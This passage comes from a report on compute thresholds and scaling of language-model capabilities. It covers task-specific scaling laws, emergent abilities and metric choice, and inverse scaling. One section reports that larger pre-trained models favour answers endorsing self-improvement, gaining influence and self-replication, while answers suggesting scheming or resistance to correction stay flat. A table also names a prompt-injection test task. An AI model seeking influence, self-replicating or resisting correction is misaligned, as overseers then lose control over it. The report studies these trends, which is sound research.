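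The choice of test can matter even more than the pass mark. On the same reading of the constants, models reach 10 per cent on LBPP at about 1.5 × 10²² FLOPs, roughly a hundred times the compute required for the same score on HumanEval. Both are programming tests, and the models had the same training, so a claim about how much compute "coding" requires means little without the name of the test.

Across the twelve benchmarks, the slope α ranges from 0.129 for WebQS to 0.373 for GSM8K. Ten times the compute multiplies −log Q by 0.74 on WebQS and by 0.42 on GSM8K. This supports the idea that some capabilities gain less than others from each tenfold increase.

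The experiment gives less support to the idea that capabilities with higher thresholds also improve more slowly. Models need more compute to start improving on GSM8K than on HumanEval, but they then improve much faster on GSM8K. LBPP has a higher threshold than either and one of the shallowest slopes. There is no clear pattern in either direction, given that the experiment covers only twelve benchmarks and LBPP scores were still low when it ended.

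A low ceiling, the third way in which a task can be harder, is difficult to detect with these curves. Under the basic law, enough compute would always bring the score to 100 per cent. Krajewski and colleagues also tried a version with the ceiling as an extra constant, and estimated ceilings of about 90 per cent for PIQA, a test of physical common sense, and 91 per cent for HellaSwag, in which models choose the best ending for a passage. Both estimates are believable, since many benchmarks contain some wrong or ambiguous questions.

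For WebQS, however, the fitted ceiling was 51 per cent. The team thinks this is unlikely to be correct because all the models used for the fit were far from a perfect score. This version of the law still predicted the largest models' WebQS scores better than the basic law did, so a curve can be accurate over the next few multiples of compute even if it is badly wrong about where progress stops.

### How slopes depend on the training recipe

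Changing the training data can raise a threshold by more than any of the differences between tasks in the table. Krajewski and colleagues trained a second set of models with the same recipe on C4, a collection of web text, without adding code or maths. On eight of the benchmarks, these models scored well above chance and followed the direct law about as closely as the first set had. On code and maths, they performed no better than chance, even at the largest budget, nearly 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs.

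With the original mixture, HumanEval reached 10 per cent at 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. Its threshold on C4 must therefore be more than 40 times higher, and possibly no amount of training on C4 would be enough. The GSM8K threshold is more than ten times higher on C4 than on the original mixture. Someone who had only the C4 results might conclude that programming needs far more compute than answering science questions, when the models had very little code to learn from.

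The training data may also have influenced the steep slope for school maths. A tenth of the original mixture was mathematical reasoning, and the amount used to train each model grew with its training budget, from under a billion tokens in many of the smaller runs to nearly 36 billion in the largest. Training on less maths might have produced a higher threshold, a shallower slope, or both. The C4 scores never rose far enough to fit a curve, so they can't distinguish between these possibilities.

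How developers divide compute between parameters and tokens matters less, but enough to affect a comparison. The formula with separate terms for N and D predicts that a model trained on 20 tokens per parameter needs about 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOPs to reach 10 per cent on HumanEval, and about twice that at 160 tokens per parameter. Its predictions were off by 1.8 points on average on held-out runs, which included every run at 160 tokens per parameter.

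Roberts and colleagues (2025) report that knowledge and reasoning do best with different mixes of parameters and data. If so, a series of models trained at one fixed ratio of tokens to parameters will slightly overstate the compute needed for any task that a different ratio would suit better. The Apple constants give a rough idea of the possible size of this effect. At 10²² FLOPs, they imply a best ratio of about 16 tokens per parameter for TriviaQA, 21 for GSM8K and 10 for HumanEval.

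For LBPP, the constants imply a ratio of about 100. The ratios do not divide neatly into one group for knowledge and another for reasoning, and those for the two coding tests are further apart than those for factual recall and school maths. The LBPP ratio is uncertain because scores on the test were so low. At this scale, changing it from 20 to 100 raises the predicted LBPP score only from 8.0 to 8.7 per cent.

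Architecture can affect the slope too. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) found designs that change the exponent, although researchers have generally assumed that a better architecture only reduces the compute needed for a given loss by a constant factor. One of their designs adds layers to the model partway through training. At 10²⁰ FLOPs, a standard model needs about 1.55 times as much compute to reach the same loss. The factor rises to 1.8 at 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOPs, and the fitted curves give 2.7 at 10²⁵ FLOPs.

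Chen and colleagues tuned the settings for each architecture separately to make the comparison fair. They also trained one model with eight times the compute of any run used in the fit, and its loss matched the predicted curve. The factor of 2.7 comes from a much longer extrapolation. The exponents describe loss, so a particular task could gain more or less than the average token. Even so, a shallow slope measured on today's architectures may not hold for later ones.

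### Gaps between subjects, dialects and risks

The missing capabilities might be ones that improve more slowly than existing ones, in which case the gap between them would widen as compute grows. Held and colleagues measured changes of this kind directly by comparing how quickly errors fall on two sets of text. If both errors follow power laws, so does their ratio:

$$G(C) = \gamma\, C^{\Delta\beta}$$

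G is the error on the set of interest divided by the error on a baseline set, γ sets the initial gap, and Δβ is the difference between the two exponents. As compute grows, performance on the set of interest catches up with the baseline if Δβ is negative and falls further behind if Δβ is positive, even though the model may be improving on both sets.

The researchers trained 255 models at compute budgets of 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOPs, 85 on each of three collections of training text. At each budget they tried models of several sizes and used the size that gave the lowest loss. They measured error mainly as a form of loss, which avoids the flat stretches in scores where small models perform at chance.

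The gaps between groups of MMLU subjects narrowed with all three collections. With the Common Pile, a collection of openly licensed text, the humanities started 29 per cent behind science and technical subjects and ended within 5 per cent of them. With DCLM Baseline, a filtered collection of web pages, the humanities went from 21 to 12 per cent behind.

The authors describe this as convergence towards similar performance, but under the formula, if Δβ stayed constant, the humanities would overtake the technical subjects and continue to pull ahead. The experiment covers only a hundredfold range of compute, and its largest model used less than a third of a per cent of the compute of the largest Apple run. It shows the gaps between subjects closing among small models, which could happen because the technical subjects improved early and the others caught up later.

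Performance improved on every variety of written English with more compute, but not at the same rate. Relative to American English, Canadian English caught up slightly, Singaporean English stayed at about the same distance, and Sri Lankan and Nigerian English fell further behind. The gap for Nigerian English grew by 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points with each tenfold increase in compute.

Performance generally improved faster on those of the ten varieties that had more English speakers online when researchers collected the test texts. The correlation was between 0.82 and 0.84 for the three collections of training data. This fits the theory that rare skills take more training, although the number of speakers online is only a stand-in for how often each variety appears in the data. Differences in the style or topics of the test texts could also affect the rate of improvement.

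The ranking of the varieties sometimes changed as models grew. With the Common Pile, the smallest models did worse on Singaporean English than on Nigerian English, but this reversed at about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. Held and colleagues also varied model size and training data separately. Increasing model size changed the gaps between varieties, while adding data at a fixed model size improved performance on all of them and left the gaps almost unchanged. Two experiments could therefore find different relative slopes just because one team used its extra compute for parameters and the other for tokens.

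The last comparison used questions that Anthropic wrote, with help from models, to test for risky behaviour. Held and colleagues measured the average probability that a model assigned to answers consistent with the behaviour. Answers in favour of self-improvement, gaining influence and self-replication became more likely as compute increased. Answers that suggested scheming or resistance to correction stayed about the same or became less likely.

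These models had only been pre-trained, and the test measures which statements they assign high probability to, not whether they could carry out the behaviour or would try to. The changes for scheming and resistance to correction were also tiny, at most 0.39 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute. These results are a reason to expect trends to differ between behaviours, but they are a weak guide to what far larger models will do after post-training.

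### How often tasks follow a regular curve

The regular curves in the Apple experiment seem to conflict with the results of Lourie and colleagues, who found predictable scaling on 18 of 46 tasks (39 per cent). On the other 28, scores fell with scale, changed direction, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a clear trend, or showed no trend at all. The data came from earlier experiments by Gadre and colleagues, and the tasks included well-known tests such as HellaSwag and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions.

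To see whether trends hold when the experiment changes, Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks used in both a study by Gadre and colleagues and a later one by Magnusson and colleagues. Three had noticeably different trends. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of common sense, scores rose steadily in the later study but went up and down in the earlier one, which offered fewer answer choices. BoolQ scores trended upward in the earlier study but showed no trend in the later one, where the models covered too narrow a range of loss for a trend to appear.

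The text used to measure loss also mattered. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, models trained on one collection of web text seemed to improve sooner than models trained on another. When the researchers measured the same models' loss on computer code instead of web text, the order reversed, even though the CoQA scores had not changed.

Krajewski and colleagues present their law as an answer to such doubts. They argue that scores on a task become predictable once training compute passes a certain level, provided the data mixture stays fixed. They accept that some tests may still show steps or reversals, and that the law's constants may depend on the training recipe. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because the two teams tested different things.

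Lourie and colleagues examined the relationship between loss and scores, while the direct law relates scores to compute. The CoQA reversal is a problem for anyone who uses loss to compare models trained on different data. It cannot arise in a plot of scores against compute, because that plot doesn't require choosing a text on which to measure loss.

The teams also defined a regular curve differently. Lourie and colleagues looked for a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, and counted a sudden rise as irregular even if an S-shaped curve could describe it. The direct law is S-shaped, so it may fit some of the tasks that failed their test, but no curve that always rises could fit the tasks on which scores fell.

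Data selection probably explains more of the difference. The Apple team used twelve popular benchmarks on which its models made progress, and when fitting the direct law it left out every run that scored less than 5 points above chance. This is reasonable for estimating a slope, since scores near chance are mostly noise, but it removes the part of the curve where a forecaster would most like to know whether a sudden rise is coming.

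Question format can also make a trend look irregular. Held and colleagues tested MMLU in three formats. When models had to choose a letter, the best score was 82.0 per cent, but scale explained only 28 per cent of the variation in the researchers' measure of loss. When models had to complete the question with the text of an answer, scale explained 68 per cent of the variation, but the best score fell to 57.7 per cent. In a combined format, models saw the options and the researchers measured the probability of the letter and the full answer together. Scale then explained 61 per cent of the variation, and the best score was 81.3 per cent. They conclude that choices of format and metric explain much of the disagreement over whether task scores are predictable.

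That may be right for MMLU, but I doubt it covers everything. Hu, Lourie and colleagues found that errors from their S-shaped curves were about four times as large on unfamiliar model families as on familiar models retrained with a different random seed. The unfamiliar models differed in training data, size and architecture. So a curve that works well within one series of models can fail on another developer's model, even when the questions are asked in the same way.

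Averages are also easier to predict than the tasks that make them up. When Krajewski and colleagues applied the direct law to the average of ten benchmarks, its error on the largest models was 1.2 points, compared with 2.0 for the individual benchmarks. Among their models, the score on MMLU's sociology questions explained 99 per cent of the variation in the overall MMLU score, while the score on professional law explained none of it. A smooth curve for the overall MMLU score would therefore be almost no help in predicting when a model will become good at law.

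The experiments are good evidence that tasks have different thresholds and slopes when the training recipe is the same. They give much less reason to treat those numbers as fixed properties of the tasks, since new data, a new architecture or a new test of the same skill can change them. The method also cannot measure a slope for a task on which every model in the series scores at chance. Models of this size scored at chance on many of the capabilities that forecasters expect to need the most compute, so estimating those thresholds requires larger models or some measure of partial progress.

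## Sudden jumps and the choice of metric

On some tasks, every small model scores at chance but a larger model in the same series does well. Researchers call this emergence. If the jump reflects a real change in ability, researchers can't find the task's threshold compute by extending a curve from smaller models. If it comes from how the test is scored, a different metric might reveal such a curve.

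*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) notes that some researchers use "emergent" for anything a model can do without explicit training. The dispute over compute concerns only scores that stay flat and then rise with scale.

### The original examples

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so extrapolating from the smaller ones would not have predicted it. The paper collects dozens of examples from published results on models such as OpenAI's GPT-3, DeepMind's Gopher, and Google's LaMDA and PaLM. In the cases below, the models had no extra training on the task, and the prompt contained at most a few worked examples.

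| Task | First model to beat chance | Training FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting toxic comments | Gopher, 7.1 billion parameters | 1.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3, 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3, 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU, all 57 subjects | GPT-3, 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences (Word in Context) | PaLM, 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

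The true thresholds may be well below these figures. There is no GPT-3 model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so if only the 175-billion-parameter model passes a test, the threshold could be anywhere from 2.3 × 10²² to 3.1 × 10²³ FLOPs.

Wei and colleagues warn that these thresholds, like those in the Apple experiments, are not fixed properties of the tasks. On one arithmetic test, GPT-3 began to score above chance at about 2 × 10²² FLOPs and LaMDA at about 10²³. Other researchers found that training models to write out their intermediate steps helped with 8-digit addition starting at only 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs.

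A task that needs more compute than existing models have used can easily be mistaken for one that scaling can't solve. For example, after the largest GPT-3 model failed the Word in Context test, its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause. PaLM later passed with a similar architecture and about eight times the compute.

### How exact-match scoring bends a smooth trend

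Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jumps come mainly from the choice of metric. Suppose that an answer is L tokens long and that the test gives a mark only when every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and errors are independent, the share of questions it answers correctly is

$$Q = p^{L}$$

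The table shows what happens when L is five.

| Accuracy per token | Fully correct answers | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 8% | 2.0 |
| 0.7 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 33% | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.5 |

A model in the first row of the table gets half of the tokens right but fails 97 per cent of the questions. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the number of wrong tokens falls steadily, but the share of fully correct answers rises slowly at first and then quickly.

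Small tests make the jump look sharper. A model with a per-token accuracy of 0.2 would answer about one question in 3,000 correctly, so it would probably score zero on a test with a few hundred questions.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked this by testing four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on 2-digit multiplication and 4-digit addition. Exact-match accuracy jumped on the longer answers. When the team rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, roughly the number of tokens that must change to correct the answer, the models improved smoothly with size. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact match.

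They then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests from many contributors. In a list of emergent abilities that an earlier researcher had labelled by hand, the jumps appeared under only 4 of the collection's 39 preferred metrics. More than 92 per cent of them appeared under either exact match or a multiple-choice grade that gives one mark if the model ranks the correct option first and nothing otherwise. On tasks where LaMDA's multiple-choice grade jumped, the jump disappeared when the team used the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer.

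The 92 per cent would be stronger evidence if it came with the share of all BIG-Bench results that use those two metrics. Both are natural choices for questions with one right answer, so they would account for many of the jumps even if the choice of metric had no effect. The team replies that BIG-Bench often scores a task in several ways, and that the other metrics rarely show a jump.

A harder problem is that the formula doesn't explain why per-token accuracy would rise so far in one step. Taking logarithms gives

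$$-\log Q = L \times (-\log p)$$

The term in brackets is the model's loss per token. If this loss falls as a power of compute, the equation has the same form as the direct law that Krajewski's team fitted at Apple, with the same exponent α. At an α of 0.2, close to the value for factual recall, raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 takes about 12,000 times the compute. For the same rise to occur within the 13-fold gap between GPT-3's two largest models, α would have to be about 0.7, nearly twice the steepest slope in the Apple experiments.

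Addition may be a narrow enough skill to improve that quickly. If so, exact match only magnifies a rapid improvement that has another cause. Four models are also too few to show whether edit distance improves steadily between them.

Wei and colleagues had already considered the choice of metric as an explanation for sudden jumps. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that loss on the correct answers improved even among models that scored near chance. They still thought the explanation was incomplete, because it did not account for why the quality of intermediate steps improved or let anyone predict when scores would rise.

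### Jumps that remain under smoother metrics

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) plotted scores against pre-training loss instead of compute. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, and tested them on twelve tasks at regular intervals during training. Models of different sizes scored about the same when they had the same loss.

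On eight of the tasks, scores improved from the start. On MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and the GSM8K maths problems in English and Chinese, every model scored no better than chance until its loss fell to about 2.2.

For the two exams, the team repeated the analysis with continuous metrics. The average probability of the correct option also stayed at chance until the loss fell to 2.2. The Brier score (lower is better) improved earlier, but before the threshold no model did better than 0.75, the score for giving each of four options a probability of 25 per cent. The early improvement could just mean that models had become less confident in wrong answers, and it does not show that they could answer better than chance. Some of LaMDA's smooth Brier curves might have the same explanation.

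The multiple-choice format doesn't seem to be the whole cause either. Scores rose smoothly on RACE, a reading comprehension test that uses a similar format with worked examples. Du and colleagues suggest that the four tasks with a threshold are harder.

They also show how a threshold in loss becomes a threshold in model size. For a fixed number of training tokens, a model can beat chance only if

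$$N \geq N_0\,(\eta - L_\infty)^{-1/\alpha_N}$$

Here η is the loss at which the ability appears, L∞ is the loss that an infinitely large model would reach, and N₀ and α_N are constants. The closer η is to L∞, the larger the model has to be. If η is below L∞, no model is large enough without more or better data.

The 2.2 figure applies only to models with the same training data and tokenizer, because both affect the loss. Du and colleagues did not try continuous metrics on the maths problems, where exact-match scoring could have hidden earlier progress.

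### How wrong options weaken the link with compute

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) identifies another reason why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict. The researchers tested five families of models on twelve benchmarks and followed each question through the steps that produce its score.

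The first step is the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct answer, out of everything it could write. The second is that probability itself. The third is the correct answer's share of the total probability on the listed options. The last is accuracy, which is 1 if the correct option has the largest share and 0 otherwise.

At each step, the team measured how closely the result for each question correlated with training compute. On the science questions in ARC Challenge, about 90 per cent of questions had a correlation above 0.75 at the first step. Using the probability instead of its logarithm did not change how the models ranked. When the team compared the correct answer with the other options, the share of questions above 0.75 fell to about 40 per cent, and it fell further when they converted the results into accuracy.

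The drop occurs because the share depends on the wrong options as well as the correct one. In this invented example, the larger model assigns the correct answer three times the probability the smaller one does, but gets the question wrong.

| Model | Correct option | Wrong option A | Wrong option B | Wrong option C | Correct option's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 2% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 50% |
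| Larger | 6% | 8% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 40% |

In the team's data, the probabilities of correct and wrong options generally rose together as compute grew. But for a given probability of the correct option, the probability of the wrong ones could vary by several orders of magnitude. Replacing accuracy with the Brier score helps little, because the Brier score also depends on the wrong options.

These variations do not simply cancel out over a whole benchmark, because extra probability on a wrong option has no effect on accuracy until that option overtakes the correct one, at which point the model loses all credit for the question. The Apple team still found regular curves on several multiple-choice benchmarks, so averages can follow a trend once models are clearly above chance.

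### Easy and hard questions

A flat average can also hide scores that rise on some questions and fall on others. In *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2024) tested 56 models on MMLU's 14,042 questions, which they divided into ten groups by difficulty. They scored each answer with a version of the Brier score that uses only the correct option's share of the probability.

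On the easiest questions, scores rose with compute, fell, and then rose again. On the hardest, they fell and then rose, a pattern that also appeared in the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. The two trends roughly cancelled out at first, and the overall score began to climb when scores on the easy questions stopped falling. Wu and Lo also found versions of this pattern on five BIG-Bench tasks.

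One of the hardest questions asks which way heat doesn't flow, according to the second law of thermodynamics. Models trained with less than about 3 × 10²² FLOPs gave an average probability of 18 per cent to the correct option, "cold to hot without external energy". They gave 29 per cent to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be correct if the question left out the word "doesn't".

Part of the pattern may come from how Wu and Lo sorted the questions. They called a question easy if models below the jump did well on it, even if those models were guessing. One of the easiest questions was what share of Americans supported the Social Security Act in 1935. The small models favoured the correct answer, 90 per cent, but possibly only because it was the largest number. If medium-sized models share biases of this kind, questions where the bias happens to favour the correct answer will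 look easy and the others will look hard. The gap between the groups would then shrink when larger models started to answer from knowledge.

Wu and Lo also use the pattern to forecast scores after the jump. They fit separate curves to the easy and hard questions using only models below the jump, average the two, and convert the result to accuracy. On three tasks, this predicted the rise better than a single S-shaped curve fitted to accuracy. However, they identified the start of the jump by eye from the full set of results and chose curve shapes to suit the pattern they had found. A forecaster working before the jump would not have had that information.

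### Differences between identical training runs

Most scaling experiments train one model at each size, so a jump might depend partly on luck. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained many copies of small models that differed only in the random seed, which sets the initial parameters and the order of the data.

In one experiment, models were trained to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested on 40-digit numbers, with 200 random seeds at each model size. At many sizes, the scores formed two clusters, one high and one low. A series of single runs, one at each size, could therefore show a smooth trend or a sudden jump, depending on the seeds. As models grew, the most common score jumped, while the share of runs with at least 20 per cent accuracy mostly rose gradually.

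The exception was a sharp change at three layers. No run with fewer layers learned to handle longer numbers, but some runs with three did. Success became common only at larger sizes, so a series with one run per size would typically overestimate the minimum capacity the task requires.

To see how much this could affect a threshold, suppose a run's chance of success is 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent at five successive model sizes, each taking four times the compute of the one before. A researcher who trains one model at each size has a 10 per cent chance of recording the first success at the smallest size, and about a 9 per cent chance of recording it at the largest. The two results would differ by a factor of 256 in compute, even though the task and the training recipe were the same.

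Zhao and colleagues also tested language models on MMLU. Training the models from scratch many times would have taken too much compute, so they took two Qwen2.5 models, reset part of the last layers at random, and continued training on mixtures of news and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. When MMLU questions made up 10 per cent of the data, the copies of the smaller model (0.5 billion parameters) split into two clusters. Copies in one cluster scored near zero because they failed to answer in the multiple-choice format, while those in the other scored at least 25 per cent. All copies of the larger model (1.5 billion parameters) scored around chance or better.

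The clusters remained when the team measured loss instead of accuracy, so pass/fail scoring did not create them. However, scores near zero reflect a failure to follow the answer format more than a lack of knowledge, and resetting a few layers only roughly approximates a new training run. Nobody has trained enough copies of the largest commercial models to show whether their abilities vary in the same way.

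### How much of the dispute is settled

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking a claimed jump by changing the metric, separating easy questions from hard ones, changing the prompt, and looking for a change in how the model works. The jump in GPT-3's arithmetic holds up poorly when the metric changes. The jump on MMLU holds up better, since Du et al., Wu et al. and Zhao et al. each found a sudden rise or separate clusters with a continuous metric. But easy and hard MMLU questions follow different trends, and part of the rise comes from models learning to answer in the right format.

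There is less evidence of sudden changes inside models. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, but only in small models. The 2026 survey *Agentic Large Language Models* still calls the suddenness of emergent abilities contested.

### Predicting a jump by fine-tuning

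A forecaster can try to predict a jump without knowing what causes it. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, observed that models begin to beat chance earlier if they get extra training on the task, known as fine-tuning, and that more examples bring the jump earlier still. The team measured how far the jump moved with different amounts of fine-tuning and used this to estimate where it would come with none.

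The researchers used OpenLLaMA, a series of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They fine-tuned versions of the smallest model from different points in its training, with varying numbers of examples, and fitted a formula for the pre-training loss at which scores leave chance:

$$E(D) = k(\log D)^{\alpha} + C$$

D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and k, α and C are constants. To predict the jump without fine-tuning, they set D to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt. They then checked the prediction against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models.

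On all four benchmarks, the prediction was within 0.1 nats of the real jump (a nat is the unit of loss when using natural logarithms). The team then removed the more heavily trained versions of the small model to see how early the method would have worked. The table compares the compute of the first model past the jump with that of the best model needed for a successful prediction.

| Benchmark | How far ahead the prediction worked |
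|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times the compute |
| GSM8K | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

A margin of 0.1 nats is large compared with these distances. In a separate forecast for Meta's Llama 2 models, the team equates a fall of 0.15 nats with an increase from 70 billion to about 325 billion parameters. At that rate, a fall of 0.1 nats corresponds to a nearly threefold increase in model size. Many predictions were much closer than the margin required, but a prediction could be wrong by almost as much as its lead and still count as a success. The GSM8K result is also less certain than it appears, because one prediction failed between two that succeeded.

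The Llama 2 forecast concerned APPS, a difficult set of programming problems. The 70-billion-parameter model solved only 0.16 per cent of them at the first attempt. Snell and colleagues predicted that a model trained on the same data would start to perform better than chance at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. They had no larger Llama 2 model to test this on.

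The method can estimate a threshold for a task on which every available model scores at chance. However, it needs training examples and at least some models that succeed after fine-tuning. Both may be hard to find for tasks that combine many skills, such as carrying out a long project. The team also doesn't know whether fine-tuning teaches the ability or brings out one that the model already has. The method's longest lead, a factor of 4.3, is much shorter than OpenAI's thousandfold extrapolation for GPT-4, which started from models that could already solve some of the problems.

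### Partial progress and correct answers

A smooth metric can show progress long before a model passes a test, but it doesn't lower the compute needed to pass. In the exact-match formula, −log Q is L times the loss per token, so to score as well on a five-token answer as on a one-token answer, a model needs one-fifth of the loss per token. If α is 0.2, this takes about 3,000 times as much compute. If α is 0.373, the steepest slope in the Apple experiments, it takes about 75 times as much. Requiring the whole answer to be right therefore raises the compute threshold, even though the jump may be an effect of the metric.

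The threshold that matters depends on the use. A translation is often good enough even with a wrong word, whereas one wrong character can stop a program from running. Snell and colleagues point out that people care about a pass-or-fail result in many practical settings. Forecasting performance on such a task requires converting partial progress into correct answers, which quickly magnifies small errors.

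If a model has a per-token accuracy of 98 per cent and its errors are independent, it will get a 100-token answer fully correct 13 per cent of the time. Real errors are not independent, and a model that checks its work can correct some of them, so the true figure could be quite different. Even if this calculation were exact, a per-token accuracy known only to within one percentage point either way would put the share of fully correct answers anywhere between 5 and 37 per cent.

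## Tasks on which larger models do worse

On some tasks, scores fall as models grow, which researchers call inverse scaling. Lourie's team found falling curves among the irregular ones. Such curves make it hard to estimate how much compute a task requires. Suppose that models score 50 per cent on a task at 10²¹ FLOPs, 40 per cent at 10²² and 30 per cent at 10²³. A line through these points reaches 80 per cent at 10¹⁸ FLOPs, which would mean that tiny models already score that well.

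There are two ways to explain why scores fall as models get larger. Scores may start to rise at a scale nobody has tried, in which case the task has a threshold compute, but it lies outside the range of the data. Or training may be teaching models the wrong answer, in which case more of the same training won't help.

### The Inverse Scaling Prize

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes how this contest worked. Entrants submitted at least 300 test questions, an argument for why the failure mattered, and a plot of results from GPT-3 models. The organisers also ran the questions on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind to check whether the failure was specific to GPT-3. The models in the contest were trained with about 4 × 10¹⁸ to 5 × 10²³ FLOPs.

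Crowd workers checked a sample of each winning task, because a true-or-false test with its answer key reversed would almost certainly show inverse scaling. The workers agreed with at least 98 per cent of the answers. Reviewers also considered how strong and general the trend was, how important the task was, how surprising the result was, and how well the questions covered the task.

The contest drew 99 submissions, and eleven won third prizes of $5,000. The organisers awarded no second prize or $100,000 grand prize, mainly because no entry showed convincingly that the failure would have serious consequences in practice. The contest can't show how common inverse scaling is, because entrants were looking for examples of it.

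| Task | What the model has to do | Proposed cause |
|---|---|---|
| Resisting Correction | Repeat a sentence exactly, including its mistake | Strong prior |
| Memo Trap | End a famous quotation with a different word | Strong prior |
| Redefine | Use a new meaning for a symbol, such as π = 462 | Strong prior |
| Prompt Injection | Repeat or capitalise a sentence without obeying a command in it | Strong prior |
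| Modus Tollens | Judge arguments of the form "if P then Q; not Q; so not P" | Unwanted imitation |
| Pattern Match Suppression | Break a repeating pattern when told to | Distractor task |
| NeQA | Answer questions that contain "not" | Distractor task |
| Sig Figs | Round to significant figures, not decimal places | Distractor task |
| Into the Unknown | Pick the fact that adds useful information | Distractor task |
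| Hindsight Neglect | Judge a bet by its odds, not its outcome | Misleading examples |
| Repetitive Algebra | Solve an equation after examples with repeated answers | Misleading examples |

A "strong prior" means the model follows text it has memorised instead of the prompt. "Unwanted imitation" means it copies mistakes people make in the training data. A "distractor task" is an easier task that resembles the real one. In the last group, the prompt contains solved examples that are correct but suggest a false shortcut.

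The Hindsight Neglect task shows how a shortcut can lower larger models' scores. In one question, David has a 94 per cent chance of losing $50 and a 6 per cent chance of winning $5. He plays and wins $5, and the model is asked whether he made the right decision. The correct answer is no, because the game costs him $46.70 on average. But the prompt starts with ten solved examples in which every good bet wins and every bad bet loses, so a model could get all ten right by checking whether the player won. Small models guess, while larger ones pick up this shortcut and answer yes, which drops their scores below chance at around 10²² FLOPs.

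### Results with five times the compute

*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim et al., 2022) tested Google's PaLM models on the same eleven tasks. The largest was trained with 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, about five times as much compute as any model in the contest. Performance still fell on four tasks, but fell and then rose on six, and rose throughout on one. The table gives accuracy in per cent for every task except Prompt Injection, for which it gives loss (lower is better).

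| Task | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redefine | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 | Worse |
| Into the Unknown | 50.4 | 49.6 | 36.0 | 36.7 | Worse |
| Pattern Match Suppression | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | Worse |
| Prompt Injection (loss) | 0.3 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 1.7 | Worse |
| Hindsight Neglect | 46.7 | 20.0 | 44.8 | 88.3 | U-shaped |
| Sig Figs | 40.8 | 37.8 | 26.8 | 59.9 | U-shaped |
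| NeQA | 43.7 | 46.3 | 29.0 | 40.0 | U-shaped |
| Memo Trap | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 40.2 | U-shaped |
| Resisting Correction | 92.6 | 72.8 | 76.7 | 82.7 | U-shaped |
| Modus Tollens | 100.0 | 0.0 | 57.7 | 76.0 | U-shaped |
| Repetitive Algebra | 22.0 | 39.9 | 44.6 | 90.6 | Better |

A forecast based on only the two smallest models would have been badly wrong about Hindsight Neglect. Accuracy fell by 26.7 points between 2.4 × 10²⁰ and 3.7 × 10²² FLOPs, or about 12 points for each tenfold increase in compute. Extending that line to the largest model gives a score just below zero, but the model scored 88.3 per cent. A forecaster who also had the 62-billion-parameter model, which used about eight times the compute of the next smaller one, could have predicted the reversal.

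The other U-shaped tasks are less encouraging. The largest model beat the smallest only on Hindsight Neglect and Sig Figs. On NeQA it scored 40 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

Some of the curves are also weak evidence about ability. The right answer to every Modus Tollens question is "yes", so a model that always outputs "yes" scores 100 per cent without any logic. The fall to zero and the later recovery could partly reflect a changing tendency to output that word. Pattern Match Suppression counts as inverse scaling, but the smallest model scored under 5 per cent, so accuracy had little room to fall.

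Changing the prompt also had a large effect. When Wei and colleagues added one solved example, the scaling curves for all four tasks with worsening scores became U-shaped or flat. When the example also showed its reasoning step by step, the largest model's score rose from 36.7 to 83.4 per cent on Into the Unknown and from 40 to 89 per cent on NeQA. At a pass mark of 80 per cent, both tasks have a threshold between 2.9 × 10²³ and 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs with the step-by-step prompt, but no measurable threshold with the original prompt. On Sig Figs, however, the largest model's score fell from 59.9 to 32.5 per cent with the step-by-step prompt.

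### How two improving skills can produce a falling score

Wei and colleagues suggest that small models can do neither the real task nor the distractor, medium-sized models can do only the distractor, and large models can do the real task. They did not test this explanation.

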